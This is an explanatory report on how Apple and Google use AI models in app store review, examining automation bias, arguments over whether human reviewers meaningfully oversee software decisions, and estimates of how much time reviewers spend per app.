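# AI-Assisted Human Review in App Stores: Reviewer Reliance and Accountability

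## How app stores review apps and where AI models enter

An app store is an online catalogue from which people download software onto a phone, tablet or computer. The company that runs it (the store, for short) decides what it carries. Apple runs the App Store for its own devices, and Google runs Google Play for Android. Developers have few alternatives. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) noted in its 2026 response to stakeholder views on the two companies that, in the UK, developers must go through the App Store to reach iPhones and depend largely on Google Play to reach Android phones. A small firm can therefore go out of business if the store refuses its app, and a scam that is carelessly approved can reach a great many phones.

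Both stores use software and people to check apps. A reviewer is a person who checks apps for the store, whether for content, policy or security. Pre-publication review is the check of a new app or update before users can download it, and a takedown is the removal of a published app. Reviewers increasingly work with AI suggestions, which include anything a model shows them that bears on the decision, such as a warning that an app looks risky or a similar app for comparison. A review is assisted if the reviewer sees an AI suggestion before deciding, and unassisted otherwise.

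Almost all public information about how app review works internally comes from the two companies, through legally required reports, submissions to regulators, and yearly posts that also serve as advertising. Independent researchers have rarely watched app reviewers at work. The CMA published both companies' descriptions of their own practices but noted in a footnote that it drew no conclusions about that background material.

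### From submission to appeal

Suppose a two-person studio has built a budgeting app. It reads the text messages that banks send after each purchase and sorts the spending into categories. The app is legitimate, but it asks for permission to read text messages. Thieves also want that permission, because banks send one-time login codes by text.

Automated checks can begin before the studio submits anything. Google's post *Keeping Google Play & Android app ecosystems safe in 2025* describes tools that warn developers about policy problems while they write code, and "pre-review checks" in the console where they prepare a submission. These checks look for common causes of rejection, such as misuse of permissions or a broken link to the privacy policy. Apple also screens the unfinished versions that developers test on real users through its TestFlight service. It blocked more than 2.5 million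 TestFlight submissions in 2025 over fraud or security concerns, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026).

The studio then submits the finished app. Google's automated systems, which include machine-learning tools, screen it for possible policy violations, as they do every app and update. Google says it runs 10,000 safety checks on each app. At Apple, the app goes through automated and human review before publication. Either company's software might flag the text-message permission.

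When a person reviews an app, they follow written rules. Google's reviewers apply detailed enforcement guidelines and can escalate hard cases, according to *Play's existing practices and policies relating to app review, app ranking, and use of data* (2026), an annex to the company's promises to the CMA. Apple's reviewers apply the company's published App Review Guidelines and can also escalate cases, up to the App Review Board.

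According to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244 of them, or 23%. The same app can count as several submissions, because a developer can resubmit it until Apple accepts it. The rejections consisted of over 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates. Most rejections had little to do with crime. About half of the grounds Apple cited fall under "Performance", which covers problems such as unfinished apps and inaccurate store descriptions. Apple rejected more than 443,000 submissions for privacy violations and more than 371,000 for copying, spam or misleading users.

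Apple also reports 387,087 submissions approved after a rejection. That total presumably includes both developers who fixed a crash and resubmitted and developers who persuaded Apple that its first decision was wrong. It does not separate the two, so it is not a count of Apple's mistakes.

If Apple rejects the budgeting app, the studio should learn why. In Apple's *Commitments Concerning App Certainty and Developer Requests for Interoperability* (2026), which took effect in the UK on 1 April 2026, the company promises to explain how a rejected submission breaks the guidelines and to give the developer a right to appeal to the App Review Board. The developer may also challenge the guideline itself. Google's parallel commitments include a promise not to treat a UK developer worse solely for complaining or appealing. Both sets of commitments are voluntary, but the CMA has said that it can impose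 binding requirements if they fail.

Google and Apple keep checking apps after they are published. Apple runs tools that look for malware and for "bait-and-switch" apps, which change their function after approval, and it scans customers' written reviews for complaints that may point to a violation. A typical bait-and-switch app is a calculator that turns into a front for financial fraud. Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps for bait-and-switch tactics in 2025. It removed 166,899 apps in total that year, the great majority for fraud or as part of a continuing clean-up of outdated apps. Apple can also leave an app in the store but keep it out of the charts and search results.

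A developer can also contest the removal of a live app. Apple promises to maintain a complaints procedure for removals, and the CMA reports that Google has agreed to publish the median time it takes to act on a complaint. The published numbers on how often either company reverses its decisions need careful interpretation.

### Which apps reach a person

On paper, the two stores differ most in the middle of this sequence. Apple's *App Store* (2025), the company's third risk assessment under the EU's law on online platforms, states that App Review involves an automated element and a human element "in every case", for both new apps and updates. Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), covering the first half of that year, describes the same two levels.

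Google describes a filter. Software screens everything, and a subject-matter expert reviews a submission only if the screening finds "a potential violation requiring human review". Taken literally, that wording leaves three routes through the system:

- The screening finds nothing, and the app proceeds without a person having looked at it.
- The screening finds a possible violation that, by Google's criteria, needs a person. An expert reviews the submission.
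- The screening finds a possible violation that does not need a person.

The annex does not explain what happens on the third route. An undated Google page for the public, *How we help keep Google Play safe for users and developers*, says that automated systems "help to filter out violations at scale" and escalate apps to people "under specific circumstances", for instance when there are signs of a violation and Google wants someone to look more closely. This suggests that software rejects some apps by itself. Google does not say so outright, but it also does not claim that a human decides every rejection, so readers cannot assume that one does.

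The first route matters just as much and is easier to overlook. If only flagged apps reach a person, the absence of a flag works as an approval that no reviewer checks. A scam that the model fails to flag reaches users on the model's output alone, unless Google also sends reviewers a sample of unflagged apps (the annex mentions no such sampling) or a later check catches it. Human review in this arrangement can correct false alarms, but it can't catch the scams the model missed before they are published.

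Apple's arrangement gives every submission a chance of a second opinion, but once an app is live, Apple's process also relies on flags. Automated tools escalate suspicious apps to specialists, who decide whether there is a violation and what to do about it. Apple states that it does not act against a published app solely on the basis of automated tools. This protects honest developers from takedowns by software alone, but a dishonest app that no tool flags stays up until someone reports it or its developer submits an update.

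Apple's assurance is also limited to apps. In the same report, Apple counts 7,139,488 moderation measures "detected solely using automated means", a category that includes customer ratings and reviews that software both detected and removed. So Apple lets software act alone where it judges the stakes to be low enough, but says it doesn't do so with apps.

Models can also influence how closely a store examines an app. Google says that AI helps it "streamline review processes" for developers with a good compliance record, but it doesn't detail what a streamlined review leaves out. The budgeting studio has no record, so it presumably wouldn't get one.

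### What a model can show a reviewer

AI suggestions differ in how much of the reviewer's work they do. The budgeting app can illustrate six distinct kinds.

A *risk flag* marks the app as a possible violation, perhaps with a score or a category such as "privacy", but the reviewer still has to find what, if anything, is wrong. A *similarity match* pairs the app with another that it resembles, which helps catch copycats but can also make two honest budgeting apps built from the same template look suspicious. A *change between versions* shows what an update altered, so the reviewer need not re-examine the whole app. A *code pattern* highlights code or behaviour that resembles known malware; in this app, it might be the routine that reads text messages.

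The remaining two are closer to the decision. In a *proposed verdict*, the model recommends approval or rejection. In a *drafted explanation*, it writes the reasons, either for the reviewer to weigh or for the developer to receive. A reviewer who disagrees with a verdict and a fluent explanation has to overturn a case that has already been made, whereas disagreeing with a risk flag only concludes an investigation.

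The stores have confirmed only the first part of this list. In its May 2026 statement, Apple says it uses AI to identify complex malicious patterns, analyse app similarity and flag potentially problematic changes in updates. Google says it built its latest generative models into the review process in 2025 to help human reviewers find complex malicious patterns faster.

| AI suggestion | Apple | Google |
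|---|---|---|
| Risk flag | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Similarity match | Confirmed | Not mentioned |
| Change between versions | Confirmed | Screens all updates; no mention of showing reviewers the changes |
| Code pattern | Partly: "malicious patterns", with no word on whether these lie in code, behaviour or accounts | Partly: the same phrase, with the same gap |
| Proposed verdict | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
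| Drafted explanation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

"Confirmed" means that the company says it runs the analysis to help its reviewers. Neither company has published a picture of a reviewer's screen. "Not mentioned" is only weak evidence that reviewers don't see something. Google describes its generative models only as an aid to finding patterns, but such models are good at producing verdicts and explanations, so it would be unsurprising if Google's reviewers saw some.

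The only figure for how much human review is AI-assisted, which is often quoted, comes from Google. In *How we kept the Google Play & Android app ecosystems safe in 2024*, Google wrote that "over 92% of our human reviews for harmful apps are AI-assisted". The figure covers only human reviews for harmful apps. It is not the share of all Google Play decisions that involve AI, which would be 100% because everything is screened automatically, or the rate at which reviewers agreed with the model. Google doesn't define "AI-assisted" either, so a bare risk score and a full written recommendation might both count. The post for the following year doesn't update the figure, so the 2024 figure is the latest. Apple has published no equivalent.

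Even on the narrowest reading, most human review for harmful apps at Google was AI-assisted by the end of 2024, before generative models came in. Any account of how well people check apps there now mostly describes people working with a model's output in front of them.

The totals that the companies publish alongside these claims are weaker evidence of review quality than they appear. Google kept 2.36 million policy-violating apps out of its store in 2024 and 1.75 million in 2025. It interprets the fall as a sign that its protections deter bad actors. That may be right, and the new checks before submission might also have led honest developers to fix problems that would previously have led to rejection. But the number would also fall if Google's review had started to miss more bad apps. Google's 1.75 million also cannot be compared with Apple's 2.09 million to judge which store is stricter,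 because Google counts policy-violating apps and Apple counts submissions rejected for any reason.

### Reports that Apple approves some apps automatically

On 13 April 2026, Stuart Hall wrote in *App Store Review Delays in 2026* that Apple "appears to be using automated systems to review and approve some apps" (Hall, 2026). If true, this would remove much of the contrast between the stores. Hall is a co-founder of Appbot, which sells tools for analysing app reviews. His wording is tentative, and his written argument refers to no statement from Apple. He reasons that Apple has long automated technical and metadata checks, that it operates at enormous scale, and that automation is "now likely" extending into approval.

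The idea was believable because AI coding tools had brought a surge of new apps and developers were complaining of long waits. Those pressures give a company a strong reason to let software approve the easy cases. The complaints had grown by October, when *App Store review times are being dragged down* (Mobilegamer.biz, 2026) reported that game studios described delays of up to several weeks.

Apple wrote in August 2025 that human review takes place "in every case". That is its plainest denial, but it came eight months before Hall's post, and the process could have changed in between. The best evidence from around the time of the post is second-hand. Blake's *AI coding boom drives surge in App Store submissions* summarises reporting by the technology news site The Information that Apple had expanded its internal AI tools for reviewers while every submission still went through manual review.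 That is nearly the opposite of Hall's claim, and it may explain how the rumour started, since outsiders could mistake more AI inside App Review for AI taking it over.

Apple's statements from 2026 are looser than the one from 2025. In March it committed to having "a dedicated, expert App Review team" review apps. In May it said that this team had evaluated the year's 9.1 million submissions and that App Review had always combined human expertise with machine learning. Apple didn't promise in either statement that a person looks at each submission. It didn't retract its earlier promise either, and one wouldn't expect a company to repeat such a promise word for word in a press release.

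*Mac App Store Review Times Increasing* (2026), a running collection of developers' posts, includes an anecdote from Luc Vandal, who wrote in October that his iPhone app got through review "in 2 minutes (literally)" while the Mac version was in review for days. An approval that fast could mean that no human reviewed the app, or equally that a person glanced at a small update in which the software had found nothing wrong.

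On balance, the claim of automatic approval lacks support, and the default should be to accept Apple's statement that a person is involved each time. But the two-minute approval shows how little human scrutiny that statement may guarantee, since a "human element" has no minimum length. If a reviewer spends ninety seconds confirming the software's result, Apple's description is still accurate, but the app has received something close to an automated decision.

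### Automation bias and the two kinds of wrong outcome

Whether human review adds anything therefore depends on what reviewers do with the model's suggestions. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong, or to overlook what it does not point out. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission if the model marks the budgeting app as spyware and the reviewer rejects it without working out what the text-message routine is for. A reviewer makes an error of omission if the model finds nothing in a different app that steals login codes, and the reviewer passes over a permission that they would have questioned on their own.

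The term describes a tendency in one direction, so not every mistake by an assisted reviewer is an example of it. A reviewer might have rejected the budgeting app without the aid, too. Showing bias requires comparing what people do with and without the aid.

Developers and the public care about the outcome, which can be wrong in two ways. A wrongful decision is the refusal or removal of an app, or the closure of an account, that the store's rules did not justify. A missed decision is the approval or continued listing of an app that the rules should have excluded. Continued listing covers bait-and-switch apps, which change after approval. A calculator app, for example, may be harmless when a reviewer approves it, and the missed decision begins when the app changes into something the rules prohibit and stays listed.

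Acting on a wrong flag tends to produce a wrongful decision, and overlooking what the model left unflagged tends to produce a missed one. There are two exceptions. If the model recommends approving a scam and the reviewer accepts, the reviewer has acted on wrong advice, but the result is a missed decision. If a similarity match shows two nearly identical apps but not the licence that permits the resemblance, a reviewer who doesn't look for the licence has overlooked something the tool didn't point out, but the result is a wrongful refusal. The type of suggestion thus affects which mistakes are possible. For example, a store that shows reviewers only warnings will see few errors in which a reviewer accepts a bad recommendation to approve.

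A little arithmetic shows why the second form of the bias matters so much for the difference between Apple and Google. Let *s* be the share of rule-breaking apps that the software flags, *c* the share of those flagged apps that a reviewer goes on to refuse, and *u* the share of unflagged rule-breaking apps that a reviewer refuses when one looks at them. A store that sends only flagged apps to people stops

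*s* × *c*

of the rule-breaking apps before publication. A store that sends everything to people stops

*s* × *c* + (1 − *s*) × *u*.

With invented numbers, take 1,000 rule-breaking apps, of which the software flags 900, and reviewers who refuse 95% of what it flags. Both stores stop 855. The first store stops no more than that. If reviewers at the second store catch 40% of the 100 unflagged apps, it stops 895. If they have come to treat an app without flags as a safe app and catch only 5%, it stops 860, and looking at every submission has gained it five apps. (The sums leave out anything that the software refuses by itself, and anything that later monitoring picks up.)

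For missed decisions, the whole benefit of universal human review therefore depends on *u*. Apple hasn't published *u* or anything that could be used to calculate it. It says that its tools, by flagging patterns, similarities and changes, "help human reviewers focus their expertise where it matters most". This focus is valuable when the flags are right, but it also means reviewers give less attention to whatever isn't flagged. If their attention to unflagged material drops far enough, Apple's process works like Google's with an extra step.

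No reviewer is present on Google's first route, so there is no *u* to measure. A scam that passes there is a missed decision without automation bias. Whoever designed the process chose to rely on the absence of a flag, and made that choice once for every app. Likewise, if software wrongly refuses the budgeting app by itself, no reviewer has deferred to it. The first human judgement may come only when the studio appeals, and possibly not even then.

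Bias in individual reviewers can also affect the software. Apple says that it continually trains its monitoring tools to take account of its human specialists' decisions. Those decisions correct the model when the specialists judge independently, but if they confirm a wrong flag because the model raised it, their confirmation is recorded as a human finding. The next version of the tool may then learn, for example, that text-message access in a budgeting app is a sign of spyware.

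## Three views of what the human reviewer is for

People disagree about what a human reviewer should add once a model has screened an app. Apple and Google say that the reviewer makes the decision and the model only shows them where to look. Critics of human oversight reply that the reviewer may do little more than approve what the software has already decided. Some researchers who study how people and AI systems can share work would let the model decide wherever it is more accurate and leave the rest to people.

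Only the companies' position is specifically about app stores. The critics mostly write about governments, and the research on sharing work comes from tasks such as fact-checking, so both arguments need some adapting before they apply to apps.

### The reviewer decides and the model directs attention

The case for this arrangement starts with the different strengths of software and people. The App Store holds about 1.8 million apps, according to Apple's *Third Report on Risk Assessment and Risk Mitigation Measures* (2025). Software can compare a new submission with all of them, which no person could do. But when it finds a resemblance or a risky permission, someone still has to work out whether that breaks a rule. In the budgeting app, software can establish that the code reads text messages. A reviewer can open the app, see that it sorts bank messages into spending categories, read the studio's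 explanation, and check whether the rules allow that use.

An app may also be acceptable in one country's version of the store and not in another's. Apple notes, for example, that certain types of real-money gambling are illegal in some EU countries. Apple gives the specialists who monitor published apps training for particular languages and regions, including on cultural sensitivities. These specialists meet regularly to discuss new trends and can ask senior colleagues for guidance.

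Google puts more weight on impartiality. It says in *Play's existing practices and policies relating to app review* (2026) that its review agents have no strategic or business role within Google Play. The teams that build Google's own apps take no part in review and have no influence over enforcement. This matters because Google Play also carries apps that compete with Google's.

People can also direct the software. When Apple moderates customer ratings and comments, its staff sometimes notice a new kind of abuse and then run automated searches for other examples, at a scale that no team could manage by hand.

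The companies could add that checking a suspected problem is often easier than finding one. A reviewer who would never have found a suspicious routine among thousands of lines of code may quickly see what it does once the model highlights it. But if a model gives an app a high risk score because of a statistical pattern across many developer accounts, the reviewer may have nothing to check the score against.

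The companies' account offers little evidence that reviewers use their authority. Reviewers may disagree with the model, but neither company publishes how often they do. Google's safeguards keep commercial interests away from reviewers, but the company lists no comparable safeguard against reviewers deferring to its software.

### The reviewer's approval can conceal an automated decision

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, has made the best-known argument against relying on this kind of oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 policies that ask people to oversee algorithms in government. Such an algorithm might estimate for a judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. He argues that people often can't perform the oversight these policies demand, so the policies make flawed algorithms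 seem acceptable without fixing them.

Green supports the claim about human ability by looking at what the policies require. Some prohibit decisions made "solely" by an algorithm, but an agency can comply by having an official approve whatever the algorithm recommends. Others stress that officials are free to overrule the algorithm. This helps only if they overrule it in the right cases, and the research Green reviews suggests they often follow bad advice and reject good advice. Some go further and require "meaningful" oversight, for example by giving officials an explanation of the algorithm's output, but Green argues that explanations don't reliably help people spot the algorithm's errors.

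His claim about legitimacy is that when everyone assumes the oversight works, an agency that might have had to show that its algorithm was sound can instead point to the human who has the final word. If the algorithm then causes harm, the blame tends to fall on a frontline official who had little control over it (researchers call this position a "moral crumple zone"), while the people who built and chose the algorithm escape blame. Ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it removes the pressure to ask whether the agency should use the algorithm at all.

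The arrangement is also somewhat circular. Green and Kak (2021), in *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, observe that people have to oversee algorithms that institutions adopted to make up for human deficiencies. App stores similarly use models to find malicious patterns that people find slowly or not at all, and then rely on people to confirm them. The companies answer that confirming a pattern is easier than finding it, but this doesn't apply when the reviewer is given an unexplained risk score.

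### Whether Green's argument applies to a private store

Green notes in a footnote that much of his argument applies outside government, and he has since applied it to a private company. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports his comments to the *Financial Times* about Google's bans on Gmail accounts. He said the human overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, and that people may not be good at making or evaluating such decisions.

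The limits of human attention aren't particular to government, so this part of the argument applies to app stores if their reviewers work under similar pressure. Apple's published numbers allow a rough estimate of the time available for each submission. Apple reported 596 people dedicated to content moderation in the first half of 2025. If all of them had only reviewed that year's 9.1 million submissions, working eight hours a day for 230 days, each would have handled about 66 submissions a day, at roughly seven minutes each. The true time per submission could be shorter, because some of these people moderate adverts and customer comments, or longer, if the count omits some pre-publication reviewers. In seven minutes, a reviewer could notice that an app crashes but would have little time to work out where a budgeting app sends the text messages it reads.

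Apple's assurance that it doesn't act against published apps "solely" on the basis of automated tools has the loophole that Green describes.

More recent figures, mostly not about apps, show how little a human decision can involve. PPC Land's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*, an account of Apple's August 2026 filing in the EU, puts the company's 687 moderators at roughly 17,000 enforcement measures each over 181 days, or about 130 per working day, in the EU alone. Apple nevertheless maintains that software never removes anything or restricts an account by itself. If so, one human decision presumably covers many accounts or ratings at once. That may be a sensible way to handle large numbers of fakes, but it means an item can count as decided by a person even though nobody looked at it.

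The argument about legitimacy applies less well to app stores, because a government agency has public-law duties to the people it judges, while a store is a private company that largely sets its own rules. The store also has commercial reasons to be accurate, since scams drive customers away and a wrongly refused app earns it nothing. Because Apple and Google run both the models and the review process, neither can easily blame an outside vendor.

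But the commercial incentive is uneven, because losing one budgeting app costs Apple almost nothing but may put the studio out of business. Human review also helps the stores justify themselves to regulators. In its risk assessment under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the law on online platforms, Apple presents App Review as a key measure against illegal apps and stresses the role of human experts. Apple also gives human decision-making as a reason not to publish error rates for its automated tools. This is close to what Green describes, where the presence of a person substitutes for evidence about the software. According to IBTimes UK's *Apple's App Store released its annual report*, the missing error rates are central to a growing complaint among developers.

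Green's remedy would need the most adjustment for app stores. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and show that the proposed human oversight works, then get democratic approval before adopting the algorithm. A store could provide that evidence as easily as an agency could, but it has no electorate to approve the result, and a regulator such as the CMA would be only a partial substitute.

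### What developers say about generic rejections

Some developers believe they have already experienced the kind of review Green warns about. In *Apple's Insanely Slow & Shallow App Review is Hurting Our Business*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a game studio describes spending 30 days trying to get one submission approved. The studio says it usually answered rejections within three hours, waited more than ten days for the next review, and after three rounds still didn't know what Apple wanted changed. It suspected that AI models not yet ready for the task were sorting the submissions. Another developer replied that their last three rejections had used the same template and that nobody seemed to have watched the screen recordings Apple had asked for.

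These complaints come from frustrated people, and their claim that AI was involved is a guess. A hurried reviewer using standard paragraphs would produce the same rejections, and a generative model could easily write more specific ones. A couple of posts also can't show how common the problem is among more than two million rejections a year. The studio apparently used a chatbot to write its own post, which ends with a leftover offer to make the text angrier. An Apple representative replied that the company was investigating but didn't address the suspicion about AI.

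If the posts are accurate, they support only the narrower point that the developers couldn't tell whether anyone had examined their apps. For them, human review offered no more than an automated refusal would have. More human review also doesn't guarantee better explanations. Google quotes a 2022 finding by the CMA that many developers thought Google gave clearer reasons for rejection than Apple did, even though Google sends only some submissions to a person. That finding predates the current AI tools, and Google has an interest in quoting it.

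### The model decides where it is more reliable

If people add little to some decisions, a store could leave those decisions to the AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, sets out the reasoning for a fact-checking task, not for app review. In its scheme, a model gives a verdict and a measure of its confidence, such as how often it reaches the same answer when asked many times. If the confidence is above a chosen threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise a person decides.

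Let *p* be the share of cases in which the model is confident and *a* its accuracy on them. On the remaining cases, let *b* be the model's accuracy and *h* the accuracy of people. The model alone gets this share of decisions right:

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

If people take the uncertain cases, the share becomes

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *h*.

The difference is (1 − *p*) × (*h* − *b*), so dividing the work helps whenever people do better than the model on the cases where its confidence is low, even if the model is better overall. Jain and colleagues found this in fact-checking.

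In an invented example with 10,000 submissions, the model is confident about 9,000 and right about 98% of those, but right about only 60% of the other 1,000. People working alone are right about 90% of the first group and 75% of the second. The model would get 9,420 decisions right in total and people would get 8,850, but if the model decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, the total would be 9,570. Reviewers could also spend ten times as long on each case they received, seventy minutes instead of seven, if the store set no time aside for other work.

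Probably the best argument for keeping people away from decisions that a model makes well is that reviewers can add more errors than they fix. In this example, the model gets 180 of the confident cases wrong and 8,820 right. A reviewer who caught all 180 mistakes but wrongly overturned 3% of the correct decisions would introduce about 265 new errors.

A store could treat some errors as worse than others, which a measure of total accuracy does not do. It might require near-certainty before software refused an app by itself, because a wrongful refusal can put a small firm out of business. It might set a different threshold for approving an app that asks for access to text messages. People would decide the uncertain cases, hear appeals, and audit a random sample of the model's confident decisions.

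The idea has some support from people who don't work on AI. Tsai (2026), in *The App Store Review Process Needs Fixing*, quotes the commentator Lex Friedman, who complains that reviewing bug fixes to long-established apps takes time away from catching a fake version of the password manager LastPass. Friedman proposes a programme for trusted developers, not decisions by a model, but his argument also rests on reviewers' limited attention. Even Green allows for mostly algorithmic decisions where little discretion is needed and the algorithm is trustworthy. Some store checks probably need little discretion, such as whether an app crashes or a link to its privacy policy works, but deciding whether an app misleads its users takes more judgement.

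The main difficulty is that people can change their apps in response to the model, whereas the sentences in a fact-checking test are fixed. A fraudster can submit an app, learn from the rejection, alter the app and try again until the model approves it with confidence. Under this scheme, no person sees such an app before publication. A threshold that worked on last year's submissions may therefore fail on apps designed to get past it. Google says that bad actors already use AI to change their tactics, which presumably speeds up this process.

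Consistency makes this worse. Google presents screening every app the same way as fair, but it also means that a trick that works once will probably keep working until Google notices. Human reviewers are less predictable, which frustrates honest developers but also makes it harder for dishonest ones to reuse a trick.

Random audits can show that a model is getting worse in general, but they will usually miss a rare and deliberate exploit. With the invented numbers above, a random audit of 1,000 confident decisions would find about 20 errors, and a rise to 40 would be a clear warning. But if a new kind of scam accounted for one in every 10,000 confident decisions, the same audit would have less than a 10% chance of including even one case.

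People who favour delegation can reply that fraudsters fool human reviewers too, and that a store can retrain a model and rescan its whole catalogue far faster than it can retrain its staff. Friedman also points out that many apps load content and settings from servers their developers control, so neither a model nor a person can foresee a later bait-and-switch. Adaptation by fraudsters is therefore partly a problem for any pre-publication review, but it is a bigger problem for delegation, which relies on past accuracy to decide which apps people never examine.

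### Where the views part

The companies and Green disagree most directly about whether assisted reviewers still judge independently. How often reviewers agree with the model can't settle this. If 95% of flags are correct, a careful reviewer will accept about 95% of them, and a careless one may accept only slightly more. Cases where the model is wrong are the informative ones, because over-reliance means following a wrong AI suggestion when the same person would have judged correctly without it. A store could measure over-reliance by showing old cases with known answers to some reviewers with a wrong suggestion and to others with none, and comparing the results.

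Advocates of delegation care more about whether the reviewer and the model together beat the model alone. The stores' claims about greater speed and accuracy don't settle this, since a reviewer with a model can easily outperform a reviewer without one and still do worse than the model by itself. Reviewers' independence doesn't settle it either. Reviewers who nearly always defer can still improve on the model if their rare objections are usually right, and very independent reviewers can make the results worse by overruling it when it is correct. Evidence of rubber-stamping would therefore undermine the companies' account, but it wouldn't show that a store should remove the reviewer.

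Experiments can't fully settle whose decision the result is. Suppose a model flags the budgeting app's access to text messages and a reviewer rejects the app after seven minutes. The companies would say the decision was the reviewer's, because the reviewer could have approved the app. Green would say that this formal power means little if reviewers in that position almost never use it, and that the people who designed the process should answer for the outcome. If the model had refused the app by itself, the decision would belong to whoever set the threshold. The studio would ask for the reviewer's reasons on the companies' view, evidence that reviewers catch the model's mistakes on Green's, and a justification of the threshold if the model had decided alone.

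## How AI assistance changes the reviewer's work

AI suggestions can change a reviewer's job even if the reviewer never follows a wrong one. They can affect which apps a reviewer sees, where the reviewer looks first, how long each app gets, and whether the task is to find a problem or to confirm one that software found. The stores document only some of these effects, so one has to infer the rest from older evidence about Apple's reviewers and from research on comparable tasks, such as baggage screening.

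### What a court heard in 2021

The most detailed evidence about app reviewers comes from Epic Games v. Apple. Epic, which makes the game Fortnite, sued Apple over its control of how iPhone users get apps, and the case went to trial in California in May 2021. Apple argued in its defence, partly, that its review process keeps users safe, so both sides presented evidence about how that process works.

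Trystan Kosmynka, a senior director of App Review, testified that more than 500 people reviewed about 100,000 apps a week, according to 9to5Mac's *App Store review process has over 500 human experts*. Before a person reviewed an app, software analysed its code, monitored it running, and compared it with others in the store to find scams and copies. Human review at Apple therefore followed automated checks well before the current generation of AI models.

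Each reviewer handles an average of about 200 apps a week, but review times vary widely. AppleInsider's *First look at App Store human review station* reports that Kosmynka, when asked about the updates developers send in, said "some take hours, some up to a minute".

Reviewers had worked at a similar pace for years. In the App Store's second year, 40 reviewers handled 8,500 apps and updates a week, each of which was reviewed twice. Fortune (2009) cited CNET's estimate that this left each reviewer about six minutes per app. A decade later, 9to5Mac (2019) cited a CNBC report that about 300 reviewers had daily quotas of 50 to 100 apps, and that a program called Watchtower tracked how many each person reviewed per hour.

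Epic Games argued that such review was superficial. Its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2021), which despite the title is a proposal to the judge, cites an internal Apple principle that staff "review" apps and do not "test" them. An Apple witness said testing would mean using most of an app's functions under different conditions and trying to make the app fail. The filing also quotes Apple's anti-fraud team, which compared app reviewers to airport security staff "under pressure to move people through".

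Epic picked these passages to win a case, but they come from Apple's own documents and witnesses, and they fit the reported quotas. Kosmynka also testified that his team had found new threats and well-hidden features that automated tools had missed. So even quick human review can help, though his examples don't show how often.

### More submissions and longer waits

Apple's reviewers now face far more apps. Apple received 4.8 million submissions in 2019. *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (MacRumors, 2025) reports 7.77 million for 2024, and the total rose to 9.1 million in 2025. Apple attributes the increase to AI development tools, which let people with little programming experience produce an app. In October 2026, Apple told Mobilegamer.biz that it had processed an average of 378,000 submissions a week over the previous 12 weeks. If Apple counts these the same way as in its yearly reports,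 that is more than twice the weekly average for 2025.

Mobilegamer.biz cites The Information for an 84% year-on-year rise in submissions, but The Information's article appears to cover new apps in a single quarter. Many submissions are updates to existing apps, so total submissions and new apps can grow at very different rates.

Game studios gave Mobilegamer.biz mixed accounts of how the surge had affected them. One had five apps that had been waiting more than a week for Apple's review, though Google Play had approved all five within a day. Another said reviews often took three to five days even when Apple had agreed to expedite them. A mid-sized studio with a well-established game had seen no change in how long its updates took. The studios spoke anonymously, and people with bad experiences are more likely to contact a journalist.

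Apple replied that reviews took 1.5 days on average and 14 hours for minor updates, while some new apps took longer because they needed extra scrutiny. It said it had prioritised updates to existing apps, expanded automation, strengthened abuse detection, and added safeguards against developers who resubmit an app without fixing the problem.

Apple and the studios can both be right. If 2% of submissions waited three weeks and the rest took 1.1 days on average, the overall average would still be 1.5 days, but more than 7,000 of each week's submissions would wait three weeks. Apple's average also presumably counts each submission separately, while a developer whose app Apple rejects twice has to wait through the queue three times.

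Complaints about long waits don't show how carefully reviewers examined the apps. An app can wait three weeks and then get a four-minute review. Longer queues suggest that Apple has too little reviewing time for the number of submissions, and a store in that position can let the queue grow, shorten each review, or do both. The complaints are evidence that the queue has grown, but Apple doesn't publish the figures needed to tell whether it has also shortened reviews.

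### How long each app gets

That time can only be estimated roughly. If about 600 people shared 2025's submissions, they would have had roughly seven minutes for each, but the number of reviewers is uncertain. The figure of 600 comes from Apple's EU reports on content moderators, some of whom review no apps. PPC Land explains that the 2026 count of 687 people, 77 of them external contractors, combines App Review with teams for trust and safety, advertising and intellectual property disputes. The count may also leave out people who review apps only before publication, since Apple describes that review as taking place before any "content moderation decisions". If only half of the 600 reviewed submissions, the average would fall below four minutes. If the count omits another 600 reviewers, the average would be nearly 15 minutes. The estimate is therefore precise enough only to show that reviewers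 have minutes rather than hours for each app.

Dividing submissions by people and 230 working days also allows a comparison over time:

| Period | People | Submissions per year | Per person per day | Minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 300 (CNBC's figure) | 4.8 million | 70 | 7 |
| 2021 | 500 (trial evidence) | 5.2 million, at 100,000 a week | 45 | 11 |
| 2025 | 600 (EU reporting) | 9.1 million | 66 | 7 |
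| July to October 2026 | 687 (EU reporting) | 19.7 million, at 378,000 a week | 124 | 4 |

The 2019 result falls within the quota of 50 to 100 apps that CNBC reported, which is some reassurance that the method isn't far off. The drop from 2025 to 2026 is more interesting because Apple's headcount has grown much more slowly than its submissions. Unless Apple has many reviewers outside the EU count, either people are spending less time on each app or software is doing more of the reviewing. Apple's remark about expanded automation suggests the second, but both could be true.

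AI assistance can change how a store distributes its reviewers' time. Suppose 80% of submissions are routine updates in which the software finds nothing, and a reviewer spends two minutes on each. If the overall average is seven minutes, the other 20% can have 27 minutes each. This is the best argument for assisted review, because it gives more time to the apps that need it. But if submissions grow and the overall average falls to four minutes while routine updates still take two, the difficult apps get only 12 minutes each, so all the lost time comes from the cases that most need a person.

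Apple's documented aim is to let reviewers focus where their expertise matters most. We infer that reviewers shift time from unflagged apps to flagged ones, since it's hard to see how they could focus on some apps without spending less time on others.

### Which apps reach a person

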